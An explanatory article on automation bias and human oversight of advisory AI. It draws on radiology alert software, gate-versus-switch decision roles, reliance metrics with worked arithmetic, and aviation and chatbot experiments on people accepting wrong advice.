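# Human decisions on AI advice: automation bias, oversight and the gap between a warning and an action

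## Who does what when an AI advises and a person decides?

An advisory AI system can analyse, warn or recommend, but it cannot carry out the decision. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices and armies use such systems while a person keeps the authority to decide. This arrangement can fail because the person accepts wrong advice or because a correct warning has no effect. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits. A large share of the evidence now comes from medicine, and a medical case is the easiest introduction to the subject.

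A patient comes to an emergency department confused after a fall and has a CT scan of the head. Software analyses the scan, finds a region that looks like fresh blood, and flags the patient in the worklist of the radiologist, the doctor who interprets scans. The radiologist opens the images and decides whether the patient has a haemorrhage and whether to call a neurosurgeon. In a case like this, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the software generates its alerts without help, but the radiologist may accept, ignore or override them, and keeps the authority to change and sign the report.

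### From a flag to an operation

Six steps lie between the scan and any lasting benefit: detecting, reporting, judging, deciding, acting, and learning from the result. Software can be very good at detecting and still do little for the patient, because each of the other steps can be delayed or fail in its own way.

On emergency brain scans, software finished its reading about 59 minutes before the radiologists did, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*. That figure measures only detection, and whether the patient gains an hour depends on when the alert reaches someone who can use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers 148 radiologists who received alerts from software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of the alerts arrived when the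 scan was already open. An alert that arrives then can serve as a second opinion, but it cannot move an urgent patient up the queue. When an alert did come first, the median lead was 8.8 minutes.

Judging means weighing the flag against the image, the patient's history and any earlier scans. The radiologists in the lung-clot data confirmed a clot in 84.1% of the scans the software flagged, and found no clot in 97.2% of those it passed as clear. These are rates of agreement, so we cannot tell from them whether the radiologists or the software was right about the other 15.9% of flagged scans.

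After the AI gives its advice, the person who decides is often not the person who acts. The radiologist decides what the report contains and whether to phone someone, and a surgeon decides whether to operate. *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System* (Bark, Basu and colleagues, 2024) covers this whole path at a Swedish university hospital where software flagged suspected haemorrhages in the worklist. The software processed scans from 2,306 patients. Of the 278 flagged patients with complete data, 229 (82%) had a bleed. Yet radiologists did not report on flagged scans significantly faster than on unflagged ones of the same priority. Seventeen flagged patients, all of whom had come for routine scans, got their reports at least half an hour sooner than usual, but none of them needed a neurosurgeon's attention.

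The software's flags were mostly right but had no measurable benefit. Bark and colleagues' explanation is that the referring doctors had already marked the urgent cases as urgent, and neurosurgeons often looked at acute scans themselves without waiting for the radiologist, so the most serious cases were already getting attention without the flag. This was one hospital with few emergency operations, and the same software might do more in a small hospital where inexperienced doctors read scans first.

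Learning from the outcome is the easiest step to forget. Somebody has to check afterwards whether the flag was right and tell the people who can change the software or how the hospital uses it. Otherwise, a doctor who wrongly dismisses a flag at night may never learn of the mistake.

Commentators sometimes compare AI to a mirror. *AI reveals what's broken about organisations today* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that AI makes old faults of organisations, such as bias in hiring, visible and measurable, while the remedy depends on who has the power to act. Of the six steps, AI in this role handles detecting and reporting, and people have to do the others.

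### A gate or a switch

Two phrases dominate discussion of the person's role, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", but writers use them loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that "in the loop" covers both a worker who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test instead, based on whether a decision would still be made without the person's contribution.

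A person is in the loop, and works as a gate, if the process produces no decision until they act. They are on the loop, and work as a switch, if the process produces a decision by default but they can prevent, modify or override it. For example, a radiologist who must sign the report is a gate. If the hospital changed its rules so that the software alerted the surgical team directly and the radiologist could only cancel the alert, the radiologist would become a switch, even with the same training and the same screen.

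The difference between requiring a person's approval and letting the AI's advice take effect unless a person stops it matters most when the person does nothing. Under the first arrangement, inaction blocks all the advice, including correct warnings, while under the second it lets everything through, including mistakes. A hospital that moves from one to the other therefore exchanges one risk from overworked radiologists for another.

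The test concerns only a person's causal position, not how well they do the job. A doctor who must approve every report and approves them all unread is still a gate, because nothing happens without the click. Baum and Laux say explicitly that such a doctor provides no real oversight and that a well-prepared person at a switch may protect patients better.

The person's role also depends on the decision, so a system is advisory only with respect to a particular decision. Their example is a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is a gate for the lane change and a switch for the route. A person can influence the braking only in advance, for instance by adjusting how sensitive the brakes are. Similarly, radiology software that reorders the worklist decides which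 patients wait, even if it only advises on which patients are bleeding.

Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the system, which the causal test leaves open. A radiologist who reviews a flagged mammogram could, at least in principle, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay could not. An intensive-care doctor is an intermediate case if years of automated alerts have shaped their sense of which patients are in danger. People often value the human decision-maker as an independent check, and this doctor has partly lost that independence, although nobody's formal role has changed.

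### The older scale of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, gave engineers a ten-level scale for describing how people and computers divide work. The table paraphrases the levels as reproduced in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) and adds an invented head-scan example for each.

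| Level | What the computer does | The head scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no assistance | The radiologist reads the scan unaided |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options | A list of every possible response appears |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The list shrinks to "call surgeon", "rescan", "observe" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "call surgeon" |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The surgeon's pager sounds once the radiologist clicks "yes" |
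| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes in time | The pager sounds after five minutes unless the radiologist cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The pager sounds and the radiologist gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The radiologist can look up what happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | The radiologist may or may not get a notice |
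| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The radiologist has no part in it |

The line between gate and switch falls between levels 5 and 6. This is one of nine steps on the scale, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind because it reverses the default. If the person doesn't respond, the system does not act at level 5 but does at level 6.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later refined the idea of levels by separating four stages of work (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. Haemorrhage software automates much of the analysis but hardly any of the execution. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. A radiologist who sees a flag on the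 screen has the extra task of deciding whether it is right.

Shneiderman objects that the scale, a single line from human control to computer control, implies that more of one must mean less of the other. A surgical robot is a counterexample, because it automates a great deal and the surgeon cuts more precisely as a result. Sheridan later said he was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels. They are still useful for stating whether the person or the computer acts last, but not much use for ranking designs from better to worse.

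### What counts as oversight

Human oversight means monitoring an AI system with the knowledge, authority and means to intervene. Gaube and colleagues define it more fully as a deliberate and often distributed activity that an organisation has to assign to particular people. Those people must monitor the system's operation and output, and step in when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Having a radiologist on site does not by itself meet this definition. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

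Under that yardstick, oversight can succeed to three degrees, each more demanding than the last:

- **Handover.** The person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The patient moved during the scan, the software cannot cope with the blurred images, and the radiologist reads them unaided.
- **Error detection.** The person spots a wrong output and decides whether to override it. The radiologist sees that the flagged spot is a harmless calcium deposit.
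- **Synergy.** The person corrects the system where it is wrong and relies on it where it is right, up to the point where the two together do better than either would alone.

People who talk loosely about oversight often assume synergy but provide only for handover. For handover, a doctor just has to notice that the program has plainly stopped working. Synergy is much harder, because the doctor must tell good flags from bad ones, case after case, when both look the same on the screen.

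Gaube and colleagues also spread oversight over several layers. The radiologist corrects single outputs in real time. Senior radiologists and safety staff review patterns over weeks, such as a cluster of overrides after a software update, and can suspend the tool. Compliance officers and regulators enforce the rules. The layers matter because the radiologist both uses the software and oversees it. Baum and Laux regard these as two roles, a gate and a switch, and think that combining them in one person puts critical distance at risk. A reviewer further from the case can supply some of that distance. Baum and Laux also co-wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the paper by Gaube and colleagues, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework by filling in a template for four fields, including hiring and air traffic control, rather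 than by running an experiment. This exposed some muddled responsibilities but did not measure whether the framework reduced harm.

### The names of the mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the research group that first studied the bias systematically, defines the two kinds of error that result. In a commission error, a person does something wrong because the system advised it. For example, a radiologist reports a bleed because the system flagged a bright spot, although the same spot appears on last year's scan. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, when no flag appears, a radiologist overlooks a thin layer of blood that is visible on the image.

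People also miss events without automation, so blaming automation for an omission error requires a comparison with people working unaided. Skitka made this comparison with 80 students in a simulated flight task. Half had an automated monitoring aid, which failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Overall, though, the aid raised the total number of correct responses from about 84 to about 89.

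*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) counts a mistake made on a machine's advice as automation bias only if evidence against the machine was within the person's reach. If a scan is ambiguous and the radiologist has nothing else to go on, following the machine's wrong flag is bad luck. If the hospital allots five seconds to each scan, the fault may lie with the hospital. The paper also distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees it and follows the machine anyway.

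Over-reliance and under-reliance are plainer terms, because they describe outcomes without specifying the mental process behind them. Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI advice, as when the radiologist reports a bleed after a false flag. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as when the radiologist dismisses a correct flag as another false alarm. Appropriate reliance, which takes some care to measure, is telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

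Real cases can be hard to classify. At the Swedish hospital, three flagged patients had a preliminary report of bleeding that the final report withdrew. These look like commission errors, but a specialist who re-examined the scans concluded that bleeding had been a plausible reading of each, so Bark and colleagues did not suspect the software of misleading anyone. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used such a tool daily. Only two agreed that they trusted it when it conflicted with their own first impression. That might be under-reliance or sound judgement about a tool with many false alarms, and a survey of attitudes cannot establish which.

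### Why keep the decision with a person?

The usual reasons are claims about what people do when they hold the decision, and most of them could turn out false.

The most common reason for having a person decide is that people catch the machine's errors. Gaube and colleagues, who favour oversight, concede that overseers also miss wrong outputs and add mistakes and biases of their own. This reason therefore holds only where the corrections outweigh the new mistakes. A related reason is that a radiologist may have information the software lacks, such as that the patient had brain surgery last month. If that information is what makes the human decision valuable, overrides should cluster in cases where the doctor had it.

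Values give a different sort of reason for leaving the decision to a person. A probability of haemorrhage is not enough to decide whether to operate on a very frail patient who may not want surgery. Jovchevski and colleagues go further and argue that people in high-stakes roles have a duty to exercise their own judgement, and that deferring too much to a system compromises that judgement. Researchers can observe whether people actually deliberate about values when they decide or simply process the AI's flag.

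Accountability, the need for somebody to answer for the result, comes up just as often. The worry is that an organisation makes the overseer responsible without giving them the power to prevent harm, and so creates a scapegoat. Accountability may also distort the judgement it is supposed to protect. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 32% of the radiologists felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI, which gives them a reason to accept a flag they doubt.

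Legitimacy is the hardest to test. Someone may believe that a human judge should decide prison sentences even if software would make fewer mistakes, and no error rate can refute that. But the argument assumes that the judge actually makes the decision, which can be tested.

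## How can one tell whether a person defers appropriately?

A hospital can easily count how often its radiologists' final reports agree with their haemorrhage software, but the count is a poor guide to how well they use the software. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right, and a reviewer accepts seven and rejects three. All ten decisions are right if the reviewer rejected the three wrong recommendations, but only four are right if the reviewer rejected three correct ones. The reviewer agrees with the AI 70% of the time in both cases, but accuracy can range from 40% to 100%.

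Asking people how much they trust an AI doesn't show whether they defer to it appropriately. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour, and people can rely on advice from a source they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's stated reliance on an AI and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so their statements accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even if the correlation were perfect, the statements would only predict how often people follow the AI, not whether they are right to do so.

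We therefore need to know whether the advice was right as well as whether the person took it.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Justified override |

Appropriate reliance means being good at both accepting correct AI advice and rejecting incorrect advice. A radiologist who accepts all advice accepts every correct recommendation but never catches an error, while one who rejects all advice has the reverse record.

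### What the person thought first

The table doesn't include what the person would have decided alone. If a radiologist had already spotted the bleed, their "correct acceptance" of the flag owes nothing to the software. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by having people answer first, then see the advice, and then give a final answer. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ, because when the two agree nobody can tell which one the person relied on. This gives two measures:

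- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of all cases where they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of all cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Here is an invented record of one radiologist deciding whether 200 scans show a bleed.

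| First answer | AI's advice | Scans | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 160 | 160 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

RAIR is 12/20, or 60%, and RSR is 7/10, or 70%. The advice helped the radiologist, who got 179 scans right with it and would have got 170 right without it. The AI alone would have got 180 right, one more than the radiologist got with its advice.

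RAIR and RSR have to be read together, because someone who never changes their mind has an RSR of 100%. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Without explanations of the advice, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. People therefore abandoned a wrong answer for right advice 29.6% of the time, and a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people who couldn't tell good advice from bad and stuck to their first answer about 70% of the time would produce about the same numbers.

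When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 38.9% while RSR hardly changed, at 69.5%. This looks like a small gain in discernment, although the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Other explanations only shift people towards the AI. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation. They would look successful if only RAIR were reported.

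Recording a first answer can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to an answer once they have given it, and that many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the AI's output appears. In one image-classification experiment that they reanalysed, people who answered first followed the AI less and were less accurate than people who saw its advice from the start.

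In some activities, people naturally answer before seeing the AI's advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which teams drawn from 23 experienced players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI agents, and then gave a final answer. The agents ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. When the players and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost no help in telling who was right. When both were wrong at first, the team still reached the right answer 5.5% of the time. RAIR and RSR exclude such cases, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as collaboration rather than reliance.

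### When does a reviewer improve on the AI?

A hospital deciding whether to keep a human reviewer needs to know whether the final decisions are better than the AI's own, which takes a little algebra to work out.

Let a be the share of the AI's outputs that are right. The reviewer overrides a share h of the wrong outputs and a share f of the right ones. A justified override can still end badly, for instance if a doctor correctly rejects "pneumonia" and then settles on another wrong diagnosis, so let c be the share of justified overrides that reach the right answer. Right final answers come either from right outputs that the reviewer left alone, a(1 − f), or from wrong outputs that the reviewer successfully corrected, (1 − a)hc. Adding these gives:

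final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)hc

The AI alone has accuracy a. Subtracting a leaves (1 − a)hc − af, so the reviewer helps only if:

(1 − a)hc > af

In other words, successful corrections must outnumber new mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues prove the same condition for yes-or-no decisions, where c is always 1 because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. The radiologist in the invented record failed this test, making seven corrections and eight new mistakes.

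A hypothetical reviewer catches half of the AI's errors (h = 0.5), rejects one in twenty of its correct outputs (f = 0.05), and always finds the right answer after overriding an error (c = 1).

| AI accuracy | Corrections per 1,000 cases | New mistakes per 1,000 cases | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 45 | 0.905 |
| 0.98 | 10 | 49 | 0.941 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows, but raises the weaker AI's accuracy by half a percentage point and lowers the stronger one's by almost four points. A better AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers that the reviewer might wrongly reject. For review to improve accuracy, hc/f must exceed a/(1 − a), which is 9 for an AI that is 90% accurate and 49 for one that is 98% accurate. Someone who catches half the errors can reject up to about 5.6% of right outputs without lowering accuracy in the first case, but only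 about 1% in the second. The margin is small even at 90%. If c fell from 1 to 0.8, final accuracy would be 0.895, which is lower than the AI's accuracy without review.

An AI's accuracy also limits how often a person can usefully override it. When a yes-or-no AI is 90% accurate, a person who follows less than 80% of its advice cannot beat it, according to Schoeffer and colleagues. That person overrides more than 20% of the AI's outputs, but only 10% of the outputs are wrong, so more than half of the overrides must be mistakes.

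The calculation held h constant as the AI improves, which is probably too generous. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical analysis of how organisations check AI output, points to evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. It also cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI gets more accurate.

In a small trial, a reviewer can also easily seem to improve on an AI's decisions by luck. A reviewer who can't tell right advice from wrong will not, on average, beat an AI that is better than chance. But Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if the AI is 70% accurate over ten cases and such a reviewer follows seven of its recommendations at random, the reviewer has an 18.3% chance of being more accurate than the AI.

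To estimate h and f, researchers can plant errors in the AI's output. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with an AI that rates videos of teaching. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If they had overridden every output they disagreed with, and always replaced a wrong one with the right answer, they would have improved the results of an AI with an accuracy below about 81% and worsened those of a more accurate one. But the experts changed their own ratings at nearly the same rate after wrong outputs (21%) as after correct ones (17%). Measuring oversight by the errors people notice can therefore overstate how well they act on them.

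### When some mistakes are worse than others

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, but a missed haemorrhage is worse than an unnecessary second scan. Weighting mistakes by their severity can reverse the conclusion about whether a reviewer defers appropriately.

Let B be the harm that a successful correction prevents and L the harm that a wrong override causes. Review is worthwhile if (1 − a)hcB > afL. With the AI that is 98% accurate, the reviewer made 10 corrections and 49 new mistakes per 1,000 cases. Suppose every correction caught a bleed the AI had missed, every new mistake led to an unnecessary scan, and a missed bleed is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary scan. Review then prevents as much harm as 100 unnecessary scans would cause and adds only 49, so the hospital should keep it even though it lowers accuracy.

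A review can also reduce the number of errors but increase the total harm. With the AI that is 90% accurate, the reviewer made 50 corrections and 45 new mistakes. If every correction cancelled an unnecessary scan and every new mistake dismissed a real bleed, the review would prevent 50 units of harm and cause 450.

A hospital therefore can't tell whether review helps until it has decided how much weight to give each kind of mistake. It should decide this before it sees the results, because afterwards someone who wants to keep or scrap the reviewer can usually find weights that support that choice.

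### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer might have a low f because they are good at recognising right outputs, or just because they rarely override anything. Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, separates these possibilities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check an AI for inaccurate and unfair outputs, with the AI's errors as the signal.

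Imagine that every output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer overrides whenever suspicion passes a certain level. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion of wrong and right outputs. The threshold t is the level at which the reviewer acts, measured from the midpoint between those averages. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, then:

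d′ = z(h) − z(f)

t = −[z(h) + z(f)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.05) = −1.645. The reviewer with h = 0.5 and f = 0.05 has a sensitivity of 1.645 and a threshold of 0.82. For the experts in *EduPanel*, the same formulas give a sensitivity of about 1.13 and a threshold of about 0.72. These experts were worse than the reviewer at telling wrong outputs from right ones, and slightly more willing to object.

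Different remedies change the threshold and the sensitivity. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical lowers the threshold, which raises both h and f. Only better information or skill increases sensitivity, which allows h to rise without raising f.

We can also calculate the best threshold for a given sensitivity. When c is 1, it is:

best t = ln[aL / ((1 − a)B)] / d′

If missing an error is as bad as rejecting a right output, our reviewer's best threshold with an AI that is 90% accurate is 1.34. They would then catch 30% of the errors instead of half, but reject only 1.5% of right outputs, and final accuracy would be 0.916 instead of 0.905. With the AI that is 98% accurate, the best threshold is 2.37. The reviewer would then catch only 6% of the errors, for a net gain of about one right answer per 2,000 cases. Such a reviewer does best by accepting almost all of a very accurate AI's outputs,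 unless missed errors are especially harmful or the reviewer becomes better at spotting them.

### How much better could the person have done?

Experiments often find that a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little. Yet analyses of individual decisions in these experiments often find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this contradiction arises because the usual definition of appropriate reliance doesn't separate how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases.

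Their solution is to compare the real person with an ideal decision-maker. The ideal decision-maker sees the same case, the same first answer and the same advice, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. The invented record of 200 scans gives four scores:

| Score | Definition | Scans right |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The better of always following the AI and always keeping the first answer | 180 |
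| Benchmark | The ideal decision-maker chooses between the two answers case by case | 190 |
| Constrained benchmark | The ideal decision-maker sides with the AI exactly as often as the real person did | 185 |
| Actual performance | What the real person achieved | 179 |

The radiologist and the AI disagreed on 30 scans. The AI was right on 20 of them, so an ideal decision-maker would side with it on those 20. The radiologist sided with it on only 15, and was right to do so on 12. An ideal decision-maker who also sided with the AI 15 times would do so only on scans where it was right, and would wrongly reject its advice on only the other five of those 20.

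Guo and colleagues divide the gap between the benchmark and the actual performance into two parts, each as a fraction of the gap between the benchmark and the baseline:

reliance loss = (190 − 185) / (190 − 180) = 0.5

discrimination loss = (185 − 179) / (190 − 180) = 0.6

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The two losses add up to more than 1 here because the radiologist did worse than the baseline. Persuading this radiologist to follow the software more often could recover at most five scans, and recovering the other six would require a better sense of when the software is wrong.

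Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from a law-school admission test. With the advice, people did better than either they or the AI would have done alone. Explaining the advice did not improve their results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss. If that is typical, designers should worry less about adjusting people's overall trust and more about showing them where the AI tends to fail.

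The benchmark score of 190 is based on an ideal decision-maker who can always tell who is right, but a blurred scan may not contain enough information for anyone to know. Guo and colleagues' main estimates rest on a similar assumption, because every case in these experiments is different and researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on identical ones. They checked their conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases together. Even so, no person may have been able to avoid some of the measured discrimination loss.

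More recent experiments show why the distinction matters. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7%) and without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people the AI's two most likely answers on questions where it was unsure. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but the 5.3-point rise where it was wrong was not statistically significant.

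### One radiologist, three rates of over-reliance

Researchers have not settled on a common set of measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found three schemes. Ten experiments compared only the advice with the final decision, as in the two-by-two table. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme based on whether the AI's influence on the person was helpful or harmful.

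When a person starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's right one, the schemes call this "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance" respectively. The last label is particularly confusing because most researchers use "over-reliance" only for a mistake.

The over-reliance rate also depends on the formula. The radiologist in the invented record accepted wrong advice on 13 of the 20 scans where the AI was wrong, a rate of 65%. On ten of those 13 scans, the radiologist had already made the same mistake unaided. Schemmer and colleagues' approach excludes those ten, which leaves 3 out of 10, or 30%. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides the same three scans by all 30 disagreements between the radiologist and the AI, which gives 10%. If two papers use different denominators, a difference in their over-reliance rates may reflect only the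 definitions.

Eight experiments also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance, so correct advice that people ignored received less attention. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people, mostly recruited online, and seven used a simulated AI. Even good measures from such experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how a specialist in a hospital or court treats advice from software they have used for two years.

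### Decisions without a right answer

All these measures require knowing the correct answer. For a head scan, a later scan or an operation may provide it. In other cases, the decision makes the answer impossible to observe. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

Sometimes there may be no single correct answer against which to judge a person's decision. Two competent surgeons could reasonably disagree about whether to operate on a very frail patient. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same point about personal and moral questions, and cites earlier work in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgements even when the advice was inconsistent. Raees and Papangelis find a similar problem with AI that writes text. A doctor who receives a draft letter to a patient can keep one paragraph, rewrite another and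 delete a third, so neither "accept" nor "reject" describes what the doctor did.

Researchers can use a panel of experts' judgements in place of known correct answers, but RAIR and RSR then measure how closely a person's decisions match the panel's. Researchers can also randomise which option the AI favours to measure how much the advice changes people's decisions, but this doesn't show whether a surgeon who leaned towards operating because of the advice should have kept to the original plan.

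## Why do people follow wrong advice and reject right advice?

Research on this question began in aviation. In a 1992 simulator experiment described by Jovchevski and colleagues, Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave some pilots an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of these pilots, 75% shut it down, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

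In a later simulation, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), pilots made this kind of mistake even though they knew better. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alerting system then announced a false fire, virtually every pilot shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

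In *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in highly automated cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attributed such errors to a mental shortcut in which pilots rely on the automated message instead of checking the other instruments. The more experienced pilots in the study were more prone to omission errors.

In Skitka's experiment, students with an automated aid missed far more unannounced events than students without one. The experiment also tested whether students would make commission errors, which means following wrong advice. Six times, the aid gave students a directive that their gauges or map contradicted. The experimenters had told them that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong. On average, students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

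The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. Its directives were right 94% of the time, but the students' average estimate was 82%, which gave them good reason to check the perfect gauge on the same screen. Students who thought the aid failed more often made somewhat fewer errors, so trust played a part. Errors of both kinds were also more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring. In a follow-up with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone.

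### Failing to look

The students might have overlooked the gauges, or seen them and believed the aid anyway. To find out which, Skitka gave people the contrary evidence directly. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

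On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Students generally sided with whichever source was more reliable. Similar stories about a car and a nuclear power plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had mostly failed to check the gauges, since students given both readings showed no general preference for the computer. The decisions were imaginary, though, and telling students how reliable each source was may have led them to compare the two more carefully than people do at work.

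In their responses to the stories, students also preferred doing something to doing nothing. When the power plant's computer recommended an emergency shutdown and the gauges looked normal, they leaned towards the computer (0.36). When the gauges indicated a shutdown and the computer reported no problem, they leaned towards the gauges by about as much (−0.38). Advisory systems often interrupt people to recommend an action, so some commission errors may come from this preference and have little to do with the machine. The preference depends on the risks, however, and in the car story the preference for stopping disappeared when the driver was in a dangerous neighbourhood.

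### Divided attention

Attention may explain why people fail to look at a gauge that is right in front of them. Parasuraman and Manzey emphasised it in their 2010 review of research on complacency, which here means that people detect malfunctions less well when a machine does a task than when they do it by hand. Someone with several things to do gives less attention to the task that the machine seems to be handling. This fits Skitka's flight task, in which students had to keep a target centred with a joystick while occasionally responding to gauges.

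But the students with the aid did no better at the joystick task than those without it, so any attention they saved on the gauges didn't measurably help them there. Automation bias also occurs without competing tasks. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found it in people who had only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram.

### Cognitive surrender

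Checking advice takes effort, even for a person with only one task, while accepting it takes almost none. The effort needed to check can be small, as in a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles of this type, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. On each puzzle, the chatbot gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

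People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of one's own reasoning.

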